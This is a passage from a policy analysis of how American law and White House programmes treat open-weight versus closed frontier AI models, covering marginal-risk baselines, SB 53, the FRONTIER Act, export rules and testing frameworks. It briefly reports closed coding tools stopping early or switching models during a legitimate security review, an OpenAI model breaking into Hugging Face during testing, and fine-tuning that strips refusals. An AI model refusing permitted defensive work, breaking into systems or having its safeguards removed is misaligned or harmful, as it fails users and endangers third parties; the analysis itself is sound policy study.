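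Wallace and colleagues themselves advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach a high or critical level without a clear jump in any one release. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in the British and American test. The two results came from different networks, so they don't show exactly how much open models had improved, but these models had plainly gone from failing such tests to sometimes passing them. Developers so seldom publish marginal-risk tests that nobody can say whether any release in between would have failed one. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

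### The baseline in American law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, deals with the problem through its definition of "catastrophic risk". So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill on the same kind of model. The bill defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

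Both texts exclude the risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form. If a model only repeats what is in a chemistry textbook, its developer need not count that as a catastrophic risk. But the exclusion applies only if the information is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model".

Suppose company A publishes an open model that explains a weapon-making step that no book or website explains. Company B then develops a model that gives the same explanation. B can't count the information as already public, even though anyone can download A's model, because A's model is a foundation model. B has to assess the risk as if A had never released it, and so does every company after B. In the ten-release example, each developer would have to start from 2.0%.

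The wording fixes the baseline by source, not by date, so new books and websites still count as public and the comparison doesn't have to stay in 2023. This baseline also avoids most of the unfairness to the eleventh developer, because a definition of risk determines what a company must examine and guard against but doesn't by itself forbid a release. Making B test its model is reasonable even if A's model is already public. However, the existence of A's model matters a great deal to whether a government should *block* B's.

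The clause has gaps. It covers only information that a model gives out, so it has no effect on a developer whose model carries out an attack itself. If someone asks A's model for the missing step and posts the answer on a website, B could also argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model.

The federal bill's main definition has a further weakness. For weapons, it counts only "assistance that is not publicly available", without the exclusion's words about foundation models. A company could therefore argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available and doesn't count. A court might well reject this argument, because it would make the exclusion's careful wording nearly pointless. Congress could settle the matter by repeating those words in the definition.

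A company might also say that its model didn't "materially contribute" to a disaster because attackers could have used another one. Williams and colleagues describe how some courts treat a similar defence. If a worker breathes asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease, each mine's operator can say that its own precautions wouldn't have prevented it. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

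### Applying the test to closed release

Kapoor and colleagues wanted closed release tested in the same way, so that nobody assumes it is safer. An analyst would have to examine a hosted service's defences, including how often people get round them.

In the example, suppose the developer of the first model had offered it only through its own service, and monitoring and refusals had kept the chance of an attack to 2.1% instead of 2.3%. The closed release would have raised the chance by 0.1 percentage points from the original 2%, and keeping the weights private would have avoided a further 0.2 points. A credit for closed release could reasonably reflect the 0.2 points, but the 0.1-point increase would still need attention. If attackers could easily get round the safeguards, the chance would be 2.3% either way, and the credit would reward a choice that didn't reduce the risk.

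The risk from repeated releases also adds up for hosted models. Ten that each added 0.1 percentage points would bring the chance to 3.0%. But a developer can withdraw a hosted model or repair its safeguards, so some of that increase is reversible.

A marginal risk test would sometimes favour the open model. Leading closed models are usually more capable than open ones, so a new closed model may give attackers help they can't get elsewhere. An open model released months later may add little to what people can already download. Open models also look safer when developers use an earlier closed model as the baseline, as OpenAI did with o3.

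To measure the 0.2 points in a real case, researchers would have to compare what one group could do using a hosted model with working safeguards and what another group could do using the same model without them. OpenAI switched off o3's refusals before making its comparison, so its study can't provide that number for biology.

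## Why has US federal policy left open-weight models out of export controls and testing?

The US government has twice designed controls for the most advanced AI models, and both times it applied them only to closed models. The first was a January 2025 export rule, which the next administration never enforced. The second is the voluntary testing programme of August 2026. The White House has not published that programme's rules, so the reasons for excluding open-weight models must be inferred from officials' remarks, press reports and the surrounding lobbying.

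### The export rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, issued a rule on AI chips and model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list of controlled technology. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bureau feared that such models could help foreign militaries and hackers, and could help people without specialist training build weapons of mass destruction.

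The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI diffusion rule did not control open-weight models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. For closed models, the bureau's guidelines required approved data centres abroad to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed API. But the guidelines end with a statement that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

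A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a single company outside a short list of allied countries, but not to post them online for everyone. One reason was that US export rules have long excluded published information.

Open models also affected which closed models needed a licence. The compute limit was to rise if an open model passed it, so that no closed model would be controlled while a more powerful one was free to download. For example, if someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. The rule thus judged closed models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they added to that of open models already available. This reasoning doesn't justify leaving the more powerful open model uncontrolled in the first place.

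The rule was due to bind exporters from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Its objections were unrelated to open weights: it said the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The rule was still in the regulations a year later. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

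Export controls on models returned in 2026, and again they applied to closed ones. Commerce placed controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them after about two weeks, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and State Capacity* (2026). Anthropic said that government researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. Officials could suspend access until the safeguards improved, which they could not have done if the weights had been published.

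### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the Trump administration argued in *America's AI Action Plan* that the government should encourage open models. It reasoned that start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier, companies and agencies can use them with data they can't send elsewhere, and academics need them for research. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in open models, because those that foreign businesses and universities adopt could become world standards, and it wanted those standards to be American.

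The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. NTIA had reached a similar position a year earlier, but only provisionally, since evidence of harm could reverse it. The plan makes support for open models a goal of industrial policy and lists no indicators that would end that support.

### The order of June 2026

The administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in software and gave it only to selected users. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Most of it is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against AI-assisted hacking.

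Under its section on new models, agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it and so count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose some of those partners together, so that important organisations can fix their systems before the model spreads.

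All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for publishing a model. The order doesn't mention open weights, but designation depends on what a model can do, so it could apply to a downloadable model as easily as to a hosted one.

However, the process resembles how Anthropic released Mythos, first to a small group of trusted users and later to others. An open-weight developer can follow the same order if it hosts the model before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and Mistral with Large 4.

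### What the August framework leaves out

The exclusion appeared two months later, in the framework that implements the order. Officials described it to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The invited companies included Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open models, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Reuters report summarised in UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*.

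Journalists who spoke to people familiar with the framework described the exclusion differently:

- For The Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that open models made by American companies were exempt.
- Bloomberg, in the article carried by The Straits Times, reported that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing.
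- For Politico, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the policy did not apply to open-source or open-weight models, and gave no nationality.

These accounts probably describe the same rule. Ramkumar also reported that the framework covers only closed, proprietary American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. That description excludes open models, whether American or Chinese, and on this reading it also excludes closed Chinese models.

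The accounts differ more on how long the exclusion will last. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed American reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that other open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Mitchell's report that officials were considering adding open models also suggests the exclusion could end. Neither account gives a threshold for review.

Nobody outside the process can check any of this against the framework itself. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had given no sign of when it would publish the text. Companies don't have to disclose whether they took part, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the secrecy could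 give some companies a head start. A small American laboratory can presumably publish its weights without going through the review, but it has only press reports to rely on.

Closed developers may also face more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. The framework's request for review doesn't extend to open-weight developers, so they have no comparable reason to volunteer.

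### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

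The accord is broader than the August framework. Its four commitments are meant for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and none depends on how a company releases a model. They would apply to Meta or Nvidia if either trained an open model at the frontier.

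The commitments would be harder to keep after a company publishes a model's weights. The signatories promise to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and to make sure the models don't break into other systems, which a company can't do for downloaded copies. The outside auditor could still check what the company did before publication.

The accord is also weak. No Chinese company signed it. It has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026).

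### The case for leaving open models alone

Officials have said little in public about why they left open-weight models out. The clearest statement came from Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, at a security conference in Las Vegas around the time of the August meeting. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of being finished. That argument applies equally to closed models, so it can't explain why the framework treats the two differently.

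More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, eleven days before the meeting. They argued that open models let a business choose a cheap, specialised model for routine work and keep control of its own data, and that competition among suppliers lowers prices. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

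The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they argued that wide inspection makes models safer, as it has with open-source software. The comparison has limits. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers repair it and users have good reason to install the repair. But if the problem is that a model is good at hacking, an attacker has no reason to install a version that is worse at it.

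The argument about defenders has better support. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, closed models failed to help Hugging Face respond, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, in the newsletter The Batch, describes a similar case in which the writer's team asked two leading closed coding tools to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model, so the team used other tools. These are two anecdotes, but they show a real drawback of safeguards that can't distinguish defenders from attackers.

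Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and DoorDash, a food-delivery company, uses several families of Chinese models. OpenAI and Google also signed, which is more striking because they earn much of their AI revenue from closed models, though both also publish open ones.

The letter opposed prohibiting open weights and "premature restrictions" on them, but it also called for rigorous evaluation and adversarial testing. It did not ask the White House to exempt open models from review. A voluntary review of up to 30 days is far from a prohibition, and a company could support everything in the letter and still submit its open models.

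### Amodei's case for reviewing both

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants government reviews to be compulsory and to cover both open and closed models, so the August decision was a setback for him on both counts. He has also suggested that Chinese-made models violate US rules, a concern that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials share.

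Amodei's position also has a commercial side, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open ones. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, according to a congressional report discussed in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic's models already go through government review, so extending the reviews to open models would add more to its rivals' burden than to its own.

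That is a reason to examine his proposal closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. If testing is meant to give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems, they need the warning at least as much before an open release as before a closed one, because nobody can reverse an open release.

### Kimi K3 and the alarm over Chinese models

The framework took shape while Washington was arguing about Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July. According to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, it beat every other open-weight model in independent tests of general ability, coding and agent tasks, and trailed only the top few closed models on most benchmarks. Investors began to doubt that America's lead would last, or that spending on data centres would pay off.

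Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, and of improper distillation. In this kind of distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model to copy some of its abilities cheaply. A statement from the House Committee on Homeland Security makes the second accusation more cautiously, saying that Moonshot "may have" operated a covert platform. Bloomberg had reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, but it is unclear how many Blackwell chips the government believes Moonshot has.

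Some officials considered restricting all open-weight models, which alarmed American companies that publish or use them. Others looked for ways to restrict only Chinese ones. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, predicted the administration would decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around using Chinese models.

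Policy has since moved partly in that direction. An order made public in October banned DeepSeek's models from the systems of federal civilian agencies. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their 12 recommendations include banning the models from all federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

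The chairs concluded that American companies choose Chinese models partly because no American open model offers the same performance for the price. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they proposed a national open-weight initiative to give American developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training.

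The companies in the investigation depend heavily on Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Its owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so switching could also benefit the company commercially.

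The evidence on total use is weaker. On OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to many different models, 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the report, this could greatly understate their use, because the figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines. It could also overstate their market share, because customers who use a router are shopping around, and large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are also excluded.

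Uren found the report "a bit handwavy" on security. It warns that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but that is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats these models' output as untrusted and checks the files for tampering, which is sensible with a model from any country. The argument about dependence is stronger, but it applies more to future versions than to present ones, because Beijing can't switch off a copy that an American company has already downloaded.

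The committees were also worried about a different danger from the one the August framework addresses. A ban on Chinese models in federal systems protects agencies from hidden faults in software they use, but does not stop a criminal from downloading Kimi K3 and attacking those agencies with it.

### What best explains the exclusion

The most principled defence of leaving out open-weight models would be based on marginal risk. NTIA had advised auditing closed models to predict what open models will do later, and an agency with few testers might reasonably start with closed models.

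According to Ramkumar, the framework already applies only to models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, so an open model that trails the leaders would be left out even without an exemption. Excluding open models as a class changes the result only when one of them reaches the state of the art. Releasing that model would add the most risk, so marginal-risk reasoning would favor testing it first.

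Some reports suggest officials might start reviewing open models after a jump in ability, which would fit the reasoning better. But if officials learn of the jump from a model that people have already downloaded, the review will come too late for that model.

Competition with China explains the treatment of American open models much better. It matches the Action Plan and Cairncross's remarks, and it is the reason officials have come closest to giving. They want American companies to publish models that can replace the Chinese ones, and they don't want to slow those companies down. But it doesn't explain why the government spared the Chinese models too, since a government that only wanted to favour its own companies would have been stricter with their rivals.

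A practical obstacle is probably enough to explain why the programme leaves out Chinese models. Developers choose whether to give American security agencies an unreleased model, and a Chinese company is unlikely to give one to the NSA. The government also loses less by leaving these models out, because it can download and test them once they are public. Sometimes it can start sooner, as it did with Kimi K3 while the model was still only a hosted service. Washington's other measures also don't regulate release itself. A rule announced in November restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips before they train a model, and the ban on DeepSeek applies to users after release.

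American developers do not face the same obstacle. Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI already deal with the government, and any of them could provide an open model for testing as easily as a closed one. Testing would delay them by up to 30 days, which is short compared with the months of training beforehand. Officials could ask for this without a new law such as the FRONTIER Act, because the June order already lets them designate a model by its capabilities, regardless of how its developer plans to release it.

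## What happens under laws that apply the same duties to open and closed models?

The White House left open-weight models out of its testing framework, but American legislators have mostly applied their laws on the most advanced AI to open and closed models alike. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law with no general exemption for open models, and a bill before Congress would override much of all three. A developer that publishes its weights may still have fewer duties than a closed competitor, because some duties cover only weights the developer has kept private and because most current open models probably fall below the size thresholds.

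### SB 1047

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

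A developer can't switch off a model on someone else's computer, so a duty to shut down every copy would have ruled out publishing weights. The bill avoided this by defining a full shutdown as stopping training and all copies, modified or not, that the developer controlled. A company that published its weights could have complied by being able to turn off its own servers. The duty to report incidents involving modified copies was also limited to copies the developer controlled.

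Companies that operate large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down customers' machines. But the requirement would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than running a downloaded copy takes.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. Anyone who did less would have had none of those duties, and the original developer would have had to allow for such changes in advance. The bill's list of "derivatives" was carelessly drafted. It included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which, read literally, leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove refusals. This might not have mattered much, because the developer's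 testing also had to cover later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

Duties that extended beyond the copies a developer controlled were a greater concern for open developers. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties, and could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. A closed developer could have cited its filters, monitoring and power to ban customers as evidence of care, while an open developer could have relied only on precautions that survive fine-tuning. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, many of them closed.

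SB 1047 would probably have blocked some open releases of models that it would have allowed as hosted services. That difference may be justified, since the same model can be more dangerous when anyone can retrain it.

### Three state laws

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. The largest developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law has no shutdown duty and no ban on risky releases.

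New York and Illinois adopted most of the definitions in California's SB 53. All three states define deploying a model as making it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). An API lets customers use the model and a download lets them do all four things, so both count as deployment.

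New York exempts academic research at the state's universities and a public research consortium called Empire AI, but not open models. The California and Illinois laws also have no exemption for open models in their definitions or main duties.

The table compares the three laws with the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress. All four cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Law | Takes effect | Who counts as a "large" developer | Deadline for reporting an incident | Yearly outside audit for large developers |
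|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | 72 hours | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | 72 hours | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Not enacted | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | 72 hours | Yes |

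In all three states, sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Illinois adds "researching" the model to this exception. A company could therefore give its weights to a few laboratories without publishing a report. It might also argue that a public download under a research-only licence falls within the exception, though the release's primary purpose would be hard to prove once anyone could take a copy.

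The laws put their duties on whoever trained the model. Companies that only host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. So if ten cloud companies offer the same downloaded open model, only its original developer has a duty under the law to report an incident, even though the cloud companies can see their customers' requests and the developer can't.

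New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, acknowledged part of this problem when she signed the RAISE Act. Under her statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer may describe the limits of what it knows when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated person has modified. The reporting section of the amended Act doesn't mention this allowance, but it doesn't prevent a developer from describing those limits. The Act also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

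Illinois briefly considered a much bigger concession. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, provided that the person who originally trained a model would not be a "frontier developer" when an unaffiliated person created a modified version. The sponsor probably meant only that the original developer would not be responsible for other people's versions. But read literally, the clause could have exempted a developer from the law as soon as anyone unaffiliated fine-tuned its model, which happens quickly to any popular open model. Another amendment, filed two days later, deleted the clause, and the version the Senate passed does not include it.

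### How the FRONTIER Act treats publication

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

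If the bill passed, states could no longer impose their own duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the bill targets.

The bill introduced in the U.S. House defines deployment as the state laws do, but it is clearer about companies that first host a model and later publish its weights, as Moonshot and Mistral did in 2026. The state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model. If a company publishes the weights unchanged, they are arguably not a modified version, so the company may owe no second report.

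The federal bill instead defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, and gives "releasing a model weight" as an example. The developer would have to publish a new report no later than the weights, but only if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for deciding that. Publishing the weights of a highly capable model ought to meet any sensible criteria, because the developer would have assumed in its earlier assessment that its filters and monitoring were in place.

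The bill's security rules stop applying to a model's weights once the developer publishes them. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer protects "nonpublic" weights from theft and tampering, while the state laws refer to "unreleased" weights. Without such a limit, a security duty could amount to a ban on open release.

The reporting rules suit open models less well. Under the bill, a developer must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas the states require this only if someone dies or is injured. A developer that uses the MIT licence has authorised everyone to modify its model, so it would have no unauthorised modifications to report. But a developer whose licence forbids modification for military purposes, for example, might have 72 hours to report such a modification after learning of it. The bill would be better if it limited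 this rule to nonpublic weights too.

One provision lets a developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons send its report to the Commerce Department and delay publishing it. A model released for public download could not qualify, so the provision is useful only for restricted access.

### Size tiers as a partial exemption

The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only "large" developers would also need a framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration with the government. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together exceeded both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold over the previous 36 months. "Very large" developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continually.

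Three invented companies show the effect:

| Developer | Revenue in 36 months | AI spending in 36 months | Framework and audit? | Continual outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its weights away | $40 million | $2 billion | No | No |
| Sells access to a similar model | $60 million | $2 billion | Yes | No |
| Sells access to a leading model | $6 billion | $12 billion | Yes | Yes |

The first company spends as much as the second, and its model could be just as dangerous, but it falls below the large tier because it earns less than $50 million. Its transparency report also wouldn't have to cover those dangers, because the only risk assessments the bill requires in the report are those a developer makes under its framework, and this company doesn't need a framework. It could publish the weights with a report that lists the model's languages and intended uses but doesn't assess whether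 the model could help someone build a weapon.

This would be more likely to help a company that gives away its main product, because such a company is more likely to have low revenue. It isn't an open-source exemption, though, since a closed laboratory that hasn't started selling anything would also benefit, while Meta and Nvidia would not. The state laws have the same effect at a higher revenue level, since none of the three counts a developer that earns $400 million a year as large.

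Legislators presumably included a revenue test to protect small companies, but the spending test already does that, since no company that has spent a billion dollars on AI in three years is small in the relevant sense. Removing the revenue test from the large tier would close the gap without mentioning open weights. Congress would have to make that change, because the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

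The federal bill's definition of an affiliate also needs correcting. The state laws count companies under direct or indirect control, but the bill refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill would let a rich company put its open-model work in a directly owned subsidiary without the parent's revenue counting towards the subsidiary's tier.

The compute threshold probably excludes more open models than the revenue test does. By the formula used earlier for the EU's threshold, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, and the other open models in that comparison at least 320 trillion. Mistral Large 4 probably used no more than a fifth of the threshold amount. These estimates are not conclusive because later rounds of training also count, but probably none of these models is a frontier model under any of the four laws.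 That includes Kimi K3, which completed the simulated network attack in the British and American test. Although the laws set the same duties for open and closed models, they currently seem to apply mainly to closed ones.

### Suspending a model that people have downloaded

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison.

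For a hosted model, such an order could end almost all use immediately. If the Secretary instead issued it a month after a developer had published the weights, the developer would have to stop offering the files and shut down its own service. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knew about the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. A website that kept the developer's official download page running might fall into that group. A person who already had a copy but no connection to the developer probably would not.

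The order would automatically cover fine-tuned and merged versions, as well as later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it is unclear whether it would apply to more people. If a stranger had already removed the model's refusals and was running it privately, the order would give the government little power to stop them. The government would have to use other laws, such as those against hacking or making weapons.

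The Secretary must lift any restriction if lifting it would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a restriction should be lifted because thousands of people already have the model, so one more download page would make no difference. The bill doesn't specify how the Secretary should answer this "already out there" argument.

The power would be much more useful before a model's weights are published. The Secretary can restrict particular channels of access, so an order could let a company keep its hosted service but forbid it to publish the weights. The law's duties would still be the same for open and closed models, but the remedy would depend on how a model is released, and it would apply only to a model that officials had found dangerous.

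But officials would need to know about the danger in time. A developer can publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights. Only very large developers would have a licensed assessor, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The company in the first row of the table would have neither an assessor nor a duty to register. Requiring every frontier developer to give a few weeks' notice before publishing weights would fix much of this problem.

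### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked to the press. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the newsletter thezvi that it resembles the FRONTIER Act but has stronger transparency rules, weaker enforcement and broader limits on state law. The critics he quoted focused on enforcement and state law, and did not discuss the definition of deployment or how the draft treats published weights.

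Their objections still matter for open release. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, said that before suspending a model, the government would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent and explain in detail why no other measure would prevent it. A court would then have to consider how the restriction would harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Before an open release, the only evidence of danger may be test results, and the strongest reason to act is that publication can't be reversed, which the draft, as Calvin describes it, would not instruct a court to consider.

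Charlie Bullock, who was less critical of the draft, thought there could be a good reason to limit emergency powers, since an administration could use them against a company it disliked. An open-weight developer that had criticised the government could have the same fear. But Bullock objected that the draft would not require auditors to have a government licence, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit.

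The draft follows a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would require developers to protect their model weights. Any law based on the framework would need an exception for weights that a developer publishes deliberately. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws have such an exception.

### The case for neutrality

SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year. The department should aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can check. These are good criteria for deciding whether release mode should affect a developer's duties.

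Release mode is an unstable basis for legal duties, because a company may not decide how to release a model until it has tested it, and may change its mind later. If the law depended on that decision, the model would have to be reclassified each time it changed. Outsiders can easily check whether a model is available to download, but a rule like the EU's also requires someone to interpret the licence and the developer's business model. A credit for closed release would require someone to judge how well a company controls its service.

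A neutral law also gives companies no legal reason to relabel their models. Under the EU's exemption, a company can save work by describing its model as open source. Under a credit for closed release, it could save work by describing a poorly protected service as controlled. Under a neutral law, neither label changes the company's duties, so the decision to publish can depend on the model's risks and benefits.

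Most of the duties in the enacted laws, such as testing a model, describing its intended uses and publishing a risk assessment, are also no harder for an open developer than for a closed one. California accepts a model card that contains the required information, and responsible open developers already publish model cards.

### The case against it

The same duty, such as incident reporting, can be much harder for one developer than for another. Under a broad duty to prevent misuse, like the one in SB 1047, a closed developer can improve its safeguards after release, but an open developer has to get them right the first time. If the law also imposed an unlimited shutdown duty, no open developer could comply.

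If a duty is harder to meet because open release is more dangerous, the extra burden is justified, and removing it would hide a danger of publishing the model. But a duty that nobody can perform after publication protects no one, unless the legislature intends to prohibit open release, in which case it should say so. Wording such as "controlled by a developer" and "nonpublic" removes impossible duties without exempting open models from the rest. A law that excused open developers from testing before release would go too far.

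Even these sensible limits leave closed developers at a disadvantage. Once a large open developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to pay to protect them from theft, while a closed competitor with an equally capable model must keep paying. Even if the competitor withholds its weights because it thinks publishing them is too dangerous, and offers the model only to vetted customers, the state laws require the same framework and risk assessments from it as from the company that lets anyone download its model.

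## How would a law give credit for closed release?

The state laws treat companies the same whether they publish a model's weights or withhold them, and a credit for closed release would change that. Many authors argue that closed release is safer, but few ask what a developer should get in return for choosing it, and there seems to be no detailed draft of such a law. The closest American provision is in the FRONTIER Act, which allows late reports on confidentially deployed models.

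### From structured access to a legal reward

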